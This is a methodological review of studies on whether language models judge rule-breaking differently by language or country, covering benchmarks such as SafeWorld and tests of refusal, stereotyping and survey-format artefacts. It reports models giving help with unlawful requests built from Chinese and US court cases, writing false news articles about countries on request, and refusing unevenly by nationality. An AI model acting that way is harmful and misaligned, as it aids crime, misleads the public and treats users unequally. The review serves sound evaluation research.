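A prompt's language may convey more than the user's likely location. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) proposes that people who live with corrupt officials or unreliable courts write about rules differently, and that models absorb this outlook from text in those people's language. For example, where officials routinely steal tax revenue, people may discuss tax evasion as a sensible response. A model might then judge evasion less harshly in Bengali than in Danish, even if the prompt names no country.

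Powdthavee tested this in two studies, registering the hypotheses and methods in advance. The studies covered Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, were given short stories and rated how acceptable the main character's decision was from 1 to 5. Some stories involved acts whose acceptability may depend on how well institutions work, such as paying off an official, defying a ban on protest, reporting an employer's misconduct, favouring a relative or evading tax. Control stories were about private life, such as pretending to be ill to avoid a friend's party.

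Powdthavee measured how much a story's ratings differed between languages by averaging the ratings within each language and taking the standard deviation of the nine averages. This divergence is zero if the story gets the same average rating in every language.

A large divergence doesn't show that institutions are responsible, so Powdthavee also compared pairs of languages. Each language received three scores for its country, covering corruption (C), the rule of law (L) and press freedom (F). After standardising these scores, he calculated the institutional distance between languages i and j as

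d(i, j) = √[(Cᵢ − Cⱼ)² + (Lᵢ − Lⱼ)² + (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)²]

He then calculated the average difference between the two languages' ratings. If the hypothesis is right, pairs whose institutions differ more should also differ more in their ratings, which would give a positive correlation across the 36 pairs.

The pairs are not independent, because each language appears in eight of them. An unusual set of ratings in Danish, for example, would affect all eight Danish pairs. To account for this, the Mantel test shuffles the institutional scores among whole languages, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

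In Study 1, every institutional story stated the problem explicitly, for example that officials misappropriate tax money. The results did not support the hypothesis. Average divergence was 0.188 for the institutional stories and 0.200 for the controls (p = .594). The correlation with institutional distance was .376, which was not significant in a Mantel test (p = .101) or significantly higher than the correlation for the controls. Language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

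Study 2 added an ambiguous version of each institutional story. In the explicit version of one story, a driver who has done nothing wrong pays a police officer, knowing that challenging such charges is expensive and rarely works. In the ambiguous version, challenging a charge sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, and it is unclear whether it would work this time. There were 15 stories of each kind and nine controls. The averages in the first row below come from the published figures for individual stories, except the control average, which is estimated from the published effect sizes.

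| Study 2 | Explicit | Ambiguous | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence | 0.148 | 0.180 | about 0.10 |
| Higher than control? | p = .142 | p = .007 | – |
| Correlation with institutional distance | −.277 | .158 | −.050 |
| The same without Chinese | −.243 | .517 | −.118 |

Only the ambiguous stories, not the explicit ones, diverged significantly more than the controls. But the main prediction was that ambiguous stories would diverge more than explicit ones, and that difference was not significant (p = .086). The correlation with institutional distance was also not significant for the ambiguous stories (p = .206). It became significant only when Powdthavee excluded Chinese after seeing the results (p = .033).

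He left it out because Chinese broke the expected pattern in both directions. The Danish and Chinese ratings were almost the same despite the large institutional distance, while the Chinese and Hindi ratings differed a lot despite a small one. He points to earlier findings that models answering in Mandarin express values closer to Western than to Chinese ones, and that Chinese models moderate political content.

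### The argument that explicit wording hides a prior

Powdthavee argues that post-training explains why the explicit stories showed so little difference between languages. Developers train assistants to respond consistently to subjects such as bribery and corruption. On this view, a story that spells out the corruption triggers the same trained response in every language, overriding whatever the model learned from Danish or Bengali text. An ambiguous story doesn't trigger that response, so the differences can appear.

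He also had three models classify the reasoning in a sample of answers. Reasoning styles varied more between languages for ambiguous stories than for explicit ones. But the models agreed with one another less than the registered plan required, so he treats this result as exploratory.

If the argument is right, many null results are weak evidence about what a model has learned, because the test could have hidden it. A prompt for measuring a country prior would also have to avoid all legal cues, since a single mention of corruption or punishment might replace the model's associations with a standard response.

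However, the same pattern has a simpler explanation. When a story leaves it unclear whether the courts work, a model has to fill in the answer, and it may do so differently in Danish and Bengali. When the story states that the courts don't work, the model has the same information in every language, so the ratings should converge even without any trained response. Gui and Toubia found this problem with shopping prompts, where models filled in prices that the researchers had left out. Similarly, in the simulated-crime study, the gaps between countries disappeared once the prompt threatened arrest. On this explanation, the prior exists, but the prompt supplies the answer that the model would otherwise have drawn from it. Testing models before post-training could distinguish the two explanations, because those models should lack any response that post-training created.

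Naming a country seems to have the opposite effect from the one Powdthavee attributes to naming corruption. Veselovsky and colleagues got more local answers when they stated the country, and *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models followed a country's gender patterns when asked about them but favoured men when generating media in local languages. These results are compatible with the argument, because a country's name indicates which associations to use, while a description of corruption identifies the situation.

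### How strong the evidence is

The case for a hidden prior depends on the comparison between ambiguous and explicit stories, which provides only weak evidence. Divergence was higher for the ambiguous version in 12 of the 15 pairs. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, would give p = .018. But this was not the registered test, and the 15 pairs are not independent because the stories come from only five types of scenario. Two of the three exceptions were about tax evasion, and in all three, divergence was more than 0.11 higher for the explicit version.

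The significant difference between the ambiguous stories and the controls depends heavily on which controls Powdthavee used. The controls' average divergence was 0.200 in Study 1 but only about 0.10 in Study 2. The ambiguous stories' divergence was 0.180, slightly less than that of the Study 1 controls. The two studies used different stories, and with only nine controls, the choice of stories can matter a great deal.

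The correlation with institutional distance is just as unstable. For explicit stories, it was .376 in Study 1 and −.277 in Study 2, although both studies used the same nine languages. If explicit wording hides the prior, both correlations should have been close to zero. The correlation for ambiguous stories, .158, lies between these two values, so it is hard to attribute to the wording.

Leaving out Chinese may be justified, but any of the nine languages could have been the exception, and each would probably have had a plausible explanation. Powdthavee says the result needs a new study that plans the exclusion in advance. He describes a Bayes factor of about 30 as strong evidence for a link, but that calculation treats the 28 remaining pairs as independent. The test that found the correlation significantly higher for ambiguous than for explicit stories (p = .036) makes the same assumption.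 That result would probably not have stayed significant under the registered plan's correction for multiple tests, which he did not apply.

Translation could also have produced some of the divergence. GPT-4o translated the explicit and control stories in two ways, one literal and one adapted to the culture, and the analysis averaged the ratings of both. The ambiguous stories had only a literal translation. If translation errors are independent, then roughly

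observed divergence² = true divergence² + translation noise² ÷ number of translations

The ambiguous stories had one translation instead of two, so they would diverge more even if the languages disagreed equally about all the stories. Culturally adapted versions varied more in Study 1, which could have the opposite effect, so the overall bias is uncertain. Comparing only the literal translations would remove the problem. The final question also differed between versions, naming the decision in the explicit and control versions but referring only to "the decision described" in the ambiguous one.

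Language is also a rough substitute for country. English is given the United States' corruption score of 65, although people also speak it in Nigeria, India and Singapore. Bengali is given Bangladesh's score, although tens of millions of its speakers live in India. Powdthavee found that Hindi was consistently the most permissive language for institutional stories, even though three other languages had worse corruption scores.

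Even a clear positive result would not show that models had absorbed the law. Bribery and tax evasion are illegal in practically every country, so differences in how models judge them cannot come from whether the written law permits them. The differences could come from enforcement, social tolerance or trust in the state. The ambiguous stories leave the consequences open, but they still contain cues that a law exists. In one, a tradesperson is "legally required" to report income, and under-reporting "carries legal risk".

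### Writing prompts without legal cues

A prompt for measuring a country prior should identify the country clearly and say nothing about the law. In the cannabis example, "A friend offers him three grams of cannabis" describes the act neutrally, but "A friend offers him an illegal drug" is a legal cue. So is "he checks that nobody is watching", because it implies that he could get into trouble. If the friend is called Daan and wants €20, the prompt suggests the Netherlands even before it names a country. In a version about France, these details would either contradict the country or have to change with it, so the comparison would no longer test only the country's name.

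A prompt that names no country isn't a neutral baseline, because the model may still assume a country. Researchers can ask the model in a separate conversation which country it would assume, as Miao and colleagues did, but its answer may not match the country it assumed when making its choices. Comparing named countries with one another is therefore safer.

Language and country should vary separately. A researcher could ask about the Dutchman and the Frenchman in both Dutch and French. If the Dutchman accepts the cannabis more often than the Frenchman in both languages, the country's name probably matters. If both men accept it more often in Dutch, the cause is the language or the translation. Using at least two independent translations for each version would help to separate the effect of the language from that of the translation.

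Veselovsky and colleagues found that models' stories were more similar to one another and more stereotyped when the prompt named the country than when it was written in the local language without naming it. Naming countries in a test could therefore produce larger differences between them than the same model would show if it had to infer the user's country. Running a second version with one local detail, such as a city, instead of the name would show how much the result depends on the name.

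If the researcher adds a version with a legal cue, the cue should be the only difference, so the final question, the answer format and the number of translations should stay the same. The choice of act also matters. A bribe is hard to describe without mentioning an official and a rule that the payment gets around, so almost any version contains a legal cue. Accepting cannabis or having an affair is easier to describe without one, and the law on both differs between countries.

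## Whether the assistant itself is more lenient about some countries

A model can refuse to help the Dutchman in the cannabis example find a seller even if it predicts that he will accept the drug. The assistant would be lenient about the Netherlands only if it helped him more readily than it would help the Frenchman, whatever it predicted about the two men.

Being lenient about a country can mean being lenient with users who live there, with requests about its people or events, or with prompts in its language. These can differ within a single request, as when someone in London asks in English for a false news story about Nepal. Studies of what assistants will help with often change several of these at once, so differences in leniency between countries are hard to interpret.

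An assistant could be more lenient about one country than another for at least three reasons. If it follows national law, it should help more where an act is lawful, and treat both countries alike when the act is a crime in both. If some languages received more safety training (the part of post-training that teaches a model when to refuse or warn), the same request should get different treatment in English and Nepali, whichever country it concerns. If the training text portrays the countries differently, the difference in leniency should persist within one language, even for requests that raise no legal issue.

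### SafeWorld and its model-written rules

*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu et al., 2024) is an early test of whether assistants adapt to local rules. It has 2,342 queries about the laws and customs of 50 countries, and each type of query calls for a different response.

| The user's situation | Expected response | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule of a named place | Help, and point out the rule | 27% |
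| Breaks the rules of some places, but names none | Cover the places where it would be a problem | 25% |
| Compares cultures or legal systems, or imposes one group's rules on another | Decline | 17% |
| Follows the local rules | Help without a warning | 31% |

The eleven models in the main comparison gave the expected type of response 27% to 30% of the time. An assistant that always helped without a warning would score 25% if the four response types were weighted equally, or 31% if the queries were weighted equally. The scores are therefore almost no evidence that the models adjusted their caution to local rules.

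The answer key is partly circular because GPT-4-turbo, one of the models tested, helped to create it. GPT-4-turbo wrote 100 rules for each country, then added regional variations and helped to filter the rules. It also wrote the queries and graded the responses. Three people from the relevant country checked each national custom. Nobody checked the laws, for lack of money, except in a pilot with 50 examples, where machine and human checks mostly agreed. Two annotators reviewed the final queries for validity and relevance.

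This probably inflates GPT-4-turbo's score, which was 38% of the expected rules mentioned, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. It also hides gaps in what models know, because a rule that GPT-4-turbo had never learned could not enter the test. And if GPT-4-turbo invented a law that survived the filters, a model that knew the real law would lose points.

The circularity does make one result more convincing, which is that GPT-4-turbo left out most of these rules when they applied to a user's situation. It had produced the rules when asked for them, so ignorance can't explain the omissions. Even with the correct rules in the prompt, it covered only 51% of them and gave the expected type of response 33% of the time.

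Yin and colleagues also compared Western and non-Western countries. GPT-4o covered 40% of the expected rules for Western countries and 31% for non-Western ones, but gave the expected response at almost the same rate (53% and 54%). The lower coverage suggests weaker knowledge of non-Western rules, but the similar response rates may not show equal strictness. Both rates are about twice GPT-4o's overall score, so this comparison must use a different mix of queries. If it uses only the queries about following or breaking the rules of a named place, an assistant that never warned anyone would also score about 53%, and the similar rates would show only that GPT-4o rarely warned anyone.

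Training can change this behaviour. When Yin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of good and bad responses, its rate of expected responses rose from 28% to 47%. A version trained only on pairs where the bad response was the wrong type, with no examples of false rules, reached 52%, so the model could learn when to warn or decline without being taught which rules were true.

Later benchmarks rely less on one model's memory. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a model with web search to propose local sensitivities in ten countries, and two native speakers per country chose which to include. A quarter of its 1,000 scenarios concern legal risks, such as restrictions on photography or online speech. The user asks for help with something else and mentions the problem only in passing. Across 37 models, those that were better at resisting harmful requests were not always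 better at noticing these details, so an assistant can be strict in general and still miss a local law.

*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 3,323 norms, some of them from SafeWorld. Six models distinguished universal norms from culture-specific ones more than 97% of the time. But when a statement was wrong about where a norm applies, these six accepted the error or added a new one in 40% to 42% of cases. This resembles GPT-4-turbo's failure to use rules it had written, but ScopeBench's two tasks need different knowledge. About 41% of the statements assigned a custom to a neighbouring country, and a model can recognise a custom as local without knowing which countries have it. Some of those statements may also be true. For example, the taboo on standing chopsticks upright in rice, which the benchmark lists as Chinese, also exists in Japan.

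### Unlawful requests from Chinese and American court cases

A more direct test of leniency is to ask for help with something illegal. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,747 such requests, built from Chinese and American criminal judgments and covering 269 types of offence. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the facts of each case in the first person and added a question with an unlawful aim. GPT-4o then judged whether each of ten models had given any assistance, and agreed with human raters more than 96% of the time. The table shows how often seven of the models gave no assistance.

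| | Developer's country | Chinese cases | US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (8B) | China | 72% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 63% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | US | 57% | 57% |
| o3-mini | US | 60% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | US | 83% | 85% |
| Mistral 3.1 | France | 33% | 46% |

Some models were stricter on the Chinese cases, some were stricter on the American ones, and GPT-4o was equally strict on both. If the models were following a difference between Chinese and American law, most of them should have been stricter on the same country's cases. Both sets of requests also came from criminal cases, so neither represents conduct that the law permits.

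Even a consistent gap would have been hard to interpret, because the Chinese requests were in Mandarin and the American ones in English, and the two sets came from different cases with a different mix of offences. Qwen-3 might be stricter on the Chinese set because it had more safety training in Mandarin, or because those requests were more obviously criminal. To separate the effect of language from that of law, a researcher would need to translate each request and present it under both jurisdictions.

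The type of offence had a more consistent effect. In both sets, the models examined in detail helped more with non-violent offences than with violent ones, and more with offences against public order and other collective interests than with those against a person or property. For the Chinese cases, Wang, Xie and colleagues also had the actual sentences, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave less help in cases with longer sentences. This could mean that the models had learned how severely courts punish each offence. But courts usually give longer sentences for more harmful acts, so a model that responded only to harm would show the same pattern. Offences that one country punishes much more heavily than the other would better distinguish these explanations.

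The refusals also included little about the law. Llama 3.1 refused most consistently overall but named the right kind of offence in only 0.1% of its responses to the Chinese cases and 3.4% of its responses to the American ones. It usually gave a brief refusal, so these figures may understate its legal knowledge. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of the reasons models gave for not complying were ethical, while 23% of the responses were bare refusals. A stated reason may not be the real cause, but these results give no evidence that models consult a statute before refusing.

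In another experiment, Wang, Xie and colleagues held the law constant and varied only a phrase describing the user. GPT-4o gave unlawful help more often to users described as non-religious than to religious ones, by about 5 percentage points for the Chinese cases and 4 for the American ones. For the American cases, it also helped non-White users more often than White users. Criminal law applies equally to all these groups, so the model must have responded to something else it associated with them. A country's name could also change how often the model gives unlawful help, even where the law is the same.

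More safety training did not reliably make the models stricter either. Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1 often gave more unlawful help after the researchers trained them on examples of safe responses from existing datasets. Training on pairs of better and worse responses worked better, but only slightly and inconsistently. The amount of safety training in a language is therefore a poor guide to strictness unless the training resembles the requests.

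### False news about different countries

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) compared countries within a single language. They collected 440 claims that fact-checkers had found false in eight regions, turned each into a request for a news article and translated it into eight languages. Native speakers then recorded whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the article.

Both models were more cautious about the United States than about Pakistan, Iran or Nepal. In English, Llama wrote 68% of the false stories about the United States. The rate for Nigeria was almost the same, at 69%, so wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern. The claims also differed by region, and the American ones may have been easier to recognise as false.

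A larger experiment removed that problem by replacing the countries, cities and people in the claims with blanks and filling them in for 195 countries. In English, Llama wrote 66% of the articles about the United States and 65% of those about Australia, compared with 82% for Yemen and 83% for Eswatini. The rate tended to fall as a country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index rose. The correlation was −0.355, so the index accounts for about 13% of the variation between countries. Llama graded these articles itself. In a check on the original requests, its grades matched human judgments about 90% of the time.

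National law is an unlikely explanation. American law protects a good deal of false speech that Pakistani law punishes, so a model that followed local rules on false news should have been more cautious about Pakistan.

The prompt's language clearly affects the results. For the original claims about Nigeria, Llama's rate rose from 69% in English to 100% in Nepali, perhaps because its safety training is weaker in Nepali. But language can't explain the gap between Yemen and the United States when both requests are in English. A simple language explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o's results for Igbo either, because it wrote fewer false articles in Igbo than in several languages with far more text online. Khan and colleagues found no significant link between the rates and each language's share of a large public collection of web text. However, a test with eight languages can detect only a very strong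 link, and web text is a poor measure of safety training.

The remaining possible explanation is the model's associations with the country, which need not be hostile. In English, Llama wrote 77% of the requested articles that named only a country, but 58% of those about political figures and 41% of those about other public figures. It may be less likely to write a false story about someone who appears often in its training text. American politicians and celebrities appear more often in English text than those of Eswatini, so Llama would write fewer false articles about the United States.

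The results by language give this idea some support. The gap between named people and other subjects was largest in English and French, where the link with development was also strongest. In Nepali, Farsi and Urdu, where the gap was much smaller, the link was not significant. Turkish fits less well, with a small gap and a moderate link. A better test would compare countries using only the articles that name no individual.

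### How uneven refusal can look like absorbed leniency

A model can refuse more prompts about people from one country than another even when no law is at issue. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models how they would feel about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone or working with them. The prompts gave the person's nationality and described their mental health. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none, so the difference is specific to Llama.

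Refusals like these could distort a study of lawbreaking. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a person would break a rule and counts every refusal as "no". Then

measured rate = (1 − share refused) × rate among the answers given

Suppose a model with Llama's refusal rates predicts rule-breaking in 30% of its answers about both North Koreans and Americans. If refusals are counted in the total, the measured rate would be 8.5% for North Koreans and 20% for Americans. The United States would look more than twice as lenient, although the predictions were the same. Leaving out the refusals would fix this example, but not a case where the model refuses mainly when it would otherwise have predicted a crime.

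*From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to adopt different nationalities and attribute emotions to events, and the models refused markedly more often for countries such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia. A format that allows only single-letter answers may hide such refusals, because a model that would otherwise refuse can choose the lawful option. The simulated-crime study used such a format, so some of its low rates could reflect a tendency to avoid depicting certain people as criminals.

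Legal wording can also change how often a model refuses, even when the wording doesn't indicate what the law permits. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested prompts from a benchmark of excessive refusals, with and without an opening that set a supreme-court context. For prompts on illegal conduct, the opening raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 35% to 62% in French and from 33% to 61% in German. A model might therefore appear to follow a country's strict law when it is only reacting to the mention of a court.

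*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) concluded that refusal rates on political prompts varied by model but were similar across countries. When tests do find a gap between countries, its direction can depend on the task, so a country that seems to get lenient treatment in one test may get strict treatment in another, even if its law is the same in both. A small Llama model refused more often when asked about North Koreans than about Americans, while a larger one was more cautious about false news when the target was the United States.

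## Stereotypes and artefacts of measurement

When the gap between two countries reverses from one test to the next, the model may be applying a stereotype that only some tasks bring out, or the test itself may be creating the gap. Either could produce a result that matches a country's law by accident, so researchers have to rule out both before crediting a model with legal knowledge.

### A testable definition of stereotype

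People often use "stereotype" for any generalisation they dislike. For a version that evidence can refute, take two countries, X and Y, and measure how much more readily a model's simulated people commit an act in X. The gap for act a is then

gap(a) = s + g × law(a) + e(a)

Here law(a) is how much more lenient X's law is on that act, s is a gap that is the same for every act, and e(a) is everything else. If the model relies on written law, g is positive and s is close to zero. If it relies on a stereotype, s is large and g is close to zero, so the model portrays people from X as stealing, fighting and selling sex more, even where the two laws are identical. Estimating both g and s requires some acts that the two laws treat alike and some that they treat differently.

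Studies that score each question separately can't detect this pattern. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that earlier work on models' survey answers ignored correlations between questions. The formula also needs adjusting for stereotypes such as GPT-4's single conservative-to-liberal scale, which pushed sexual and violent acts in opposite directions.

A stereotype can also exaggerate the differences between two countries or understate the differences among people within one country. To measure the second effect, researchers divide the spread of simulated answers by the spread of real ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people vary as much as real people do.

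### When a generalisation counts as knowledge

One objection is that some generalisations are true. If people in country X do evade tax more often, a model that predicts this has learned something about that country, and calling the prediction a stereotype seems unfair.

Accuracy alone would support the objection. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gave models short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and asked the models to predict 10,000 answers. GPT-4o was right 52.8% of the time. Predicting that every respondent would give their country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the 16 models and fine-tuned versions. This method had an advantage because Ziaei calculated the most common answers from the same data.

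Language models also understate how much people within a country differ. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had fine-tuned on other questions from the survey, was right 57.9% of the time and kept half of the variation in people's answers. It kept 70% to 87% of the variation in the Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% in Nigeria.

Some loss of spread is normal when a model gives its best guess, because a short description can't account for all the differences between people. Sampling from the model's full range of answers should restore the spread, but it raised the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51. Post-training seems partly responsible. Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22 before post-training and 0.59 after a first stage of instruction tuning.

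One reasonable way to tell knowledge from stereotype is to check whether the generalisation gives way to more specific information. A model that expects more tax evasion in country X has knowledge if the expected difference is about the right size, disappears for acts on which X is no different, and shrinks when a person's description points the other way. If the model carries the expectation over to such acts or people, it is applying a stereotype, even if it is right about tax evasion.

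### Nationality and presumed crime

*Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models set aside stereotypes when given information about individuals. It used the nationality questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. In one, an employer has looked up the criminal records of two candidates, an Italian and an African, and the model must say who was arrested over links to organised crime. With no further information, the right answer is "unknown". Another version states what each candidate did. The researchers also replaced the nationalities with first names typical of each.

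A bias score of 0 means no lean toward the stereotype, and 1 means the model chooses the stereotyped person every time.

| Bias score | Nationality, no evidence | Name, no evidence | Nationality, evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.002 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.107 | 0.035 | −0.001 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.290 | 0.091 | 0.029 |

The bias almost vanished once the text contained evidence about the individuals. Without such evidence, GPT-4o rarely named anyone, but when it did, it chose the stereotyped person about 84% of the time. The scores cover many stereotypes, including ones about alcohol and guns, so they don't show how strongly the models associate any nationality with crime. *Silenced Biases* (2025) asked about crime directly. In a selected example, a small Llama model strongly favoured one nationality when asked who would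 excel as an organised-crime boss.

Other tests find the opposite bias. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and eleven models descriptions of imaginary individuals with randomly varied traits. German respondents were more inclined to call a wage unfairly high if the worker was foreign, while some models were less inclined to. Some models also rated people from Syria as socially closer than people from Poland or Ukraine. Yet all eleven leaned toward the stereotype on BBQ's nationality questions when the text gave no evidence for an answer.

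Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicitly mentioning a marginalised group triggers favourable responses learned in post-training, though they didn't test this directly. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) similarly found that most applicants' nationalities had no significant effect when models chose between immigration candidates. If Weeber and colleagues are right, naming a country with a bad reputation could lower its simulated crime rate. Llama's high assault rates for the two developing countries in the simulated-crime study show no sign of this effect, but those prompts may not have named the country.

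Whether a model gives a consistent answer can also depend on the subject of the question. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) made GPT-4o-mini choose between pairs of places in 20.3 million queries. When comparing countries, it refused or gave inconsistent answers most often on personal traits such as ugliness, stupidity and laziness, and least often on topics such as safety and corruption. A model might therefore call a country unsafe but avoid calling its people lazy.

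The simulated-crime study provides a small test of the formula. Wang and colleagues report that in country A, simulated immigrants agreed to sex for money more often than other people, but stole less (0.14% against 1.14%) and committed fewer assaults (0.07% against 0.20%). A general association between immigrants and crime should have raised all three rates. However, a difference in the share of drug users could have produced any of these gaps.

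### Why a country near the average looks well understood

A model can also match a country without having learned anything specific about it. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to answer a 24-question values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The survey scores six dimensions, such as individualism. The models' scores for all 20 countries were close together, near the middle of most dimensions, while the human scores were much further apart.

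India came closest to its human scores, but Sukiennik and colleagues call this incidental because India is itself close to the global average. They therefore propose a different measure:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average ÷ model's distance from the country

A model that gave the global average for every country would score 1. The United States scored 1.99 and India 1.02, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, which means the global average would have been a better guess than the models' answers. Bangladesh scored lowest, at 0.59. Part of the error may be a general offset in the models' scores, which would not change the order of countries. A model that predicted a medium rate of rule-breaking everywhere would likewise look accurate, by coincidence, for any country with a medium rate.

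Other studies find similar compression. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that answers given as a "typical person" from a country fall short of that country's real position. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had models answer a 36-item moral questionnaire as people from 19 cultures, 50 times per culture. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between cultures on only 2 items, compared with 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.3 70B's answers to several items varied too little for Münker to run the significance test.

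Bigger models don't necessarily separate countries better. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026), the designers wrote national differences into the simulated people. The smaller of two Gemma models distinguished the six nations strongly, but the larger one barely did.

Language models can overstate or understate how much people within a country agree. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared the consensus among survey respondents in ten countries with the consensus among ten models, each given six prompts per country. On corruption, the models' shared answer matched the human one on at least 80% of items, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, the models also agreed more than people did, but their shared answer matched the human one on less than half of the items. On ethical values,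 the topic closest to rule-breaking, the models agreed less than people did. These figures partly measure how similar the ten models are, because no model simulated a whole population.

### Three assumptions behind cultural tests

Even when a test separates countries, the result may depend on how the researcher asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions behind survey-style tests in five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The first, stability, is that superficial features of the test don't change the result. The second, extrapolability, is that a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country.

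To test stability, they posed 180 opinion questions with the answer options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of human answers between 15 countries. But the sample prompts don't mention a country. A shift that affected every country equally would change how tolerant a model seems overall without changing which country it treats as more tolerant.

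They also had the models rate job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposing values such as individualism and collectivism. They varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each alone, the number of points on the scale, the model's assigned role, and whether it had to give reasons. Across six cultural dimensions, 13 of the 24 comparisons differed significantly at the 1% level. The largest effect, 0.77, came from asking for reasons when the letters differed in long-term versus short-term orientation. The effect sizes are hard to interpret because the published formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the ratings before subtracting, so unequal numbers of ratings can create a difference between identical averages. Some of the changes to the setup also aren't trivial, because a hiring manager and a job applicant could reasonably prefer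 different letters.

To test extrapolability, the researchers had models answer the same values survey that Sukiennik and colleagues used, for 65 countries. They grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller set of dimensions, and compared the groupings. The match was close to chance with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, with most of them. Human data showed the same pattern, so even among people, a country's position on one issue is a poor guide to its position on others. Each model answered for only 13 countries, so some of the models' groupings may also reflect differences between models.

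To test steerability, the models answered the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' human answers were from one another. A prompt that software had optimised using half of the human data reduced this ratio to 1.94. On these figures, people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model is.

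The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the benchmark of 0.114. If countries vary by that much on a typical question, two of them differ by about 0.16, and 6.14 times that is 0.99, which is almost the whole length of the scale and further off than random answers would be. The lower figure implies a distance of about 0.31, which is plausible but doesn't necessarily mean that the models misjudged the countries. A model that correctly gave a country's most common answer could still be that far off, because the country's average can lie a third of the scale away from that answer.

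Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality, using questions that forced a choice. The clearest evidence that the question format affects the result comes from a case study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who asked GPT-4o whose life it would rather save for every pairing of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option every time. This doesn't settle which format is right, because "no preference" may itself be a response learned in post-training, while a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a ranking.

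### How the answer format creates differences

The simulated-crime study also forced models to choose a single letter, so a preference for a letter or position could look like a preference for an act. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing an answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, with models favouring later options. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which correcting for order and labels moved models' survey answers toward an even split, so some apparent opinions may have mostly reflected a preference for certain positions.

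This kind of preference can widen the gap between two countries even if it is equally strong for both. Suppose a model's true rates of rule-breaking are 2% for one country and 10% for the other, and placing the unlawful option last doubles its odds in each. The rates become 3.9% and 18.2%, so the gap grows from 8 to 14 percentage points. Comparing odds instead of percentages avoids this, because doubling both odds leaves their ratio unchanged.

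A simple precaution is to reverse the options in half the runs, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did. Kerche and colleagues asked about every pair of places in both orders and counted a win only if the model chose the same place twice, because in some early tests it always chose the country listed first. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can also label the options with numbers instead of letters and remove the "don't know" option. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites audits in which changes of wording or point of view also altered the results of moral tests.

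In simulations of crime, refusals may count as lawful choices, but they can distort other tests too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) used logic problems with names from seven nationalities. A small DeepSeek model refused 46% of the problems with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. Its accuracy varied by about 21 points between nationalities when refusals counted as errors, but by only about 6 points on the problems it answered. Excluding answers can also mislead, because the remaining answers may not be representative if the exclusions are concentrated in certain countries. Ziaei excluded unreadable answers, which removed 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

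Translation can distort the answer options as well as the scene, if an option sounds firmer or more shameful in one language than in another. Prompting in the local language also doesn't reliably bring answers closer to local values. In Sukiennik and colleagues' study, American models matched Chinese values better when prompted in Chinese than in English, but Chinese models showed the opposite pattern.

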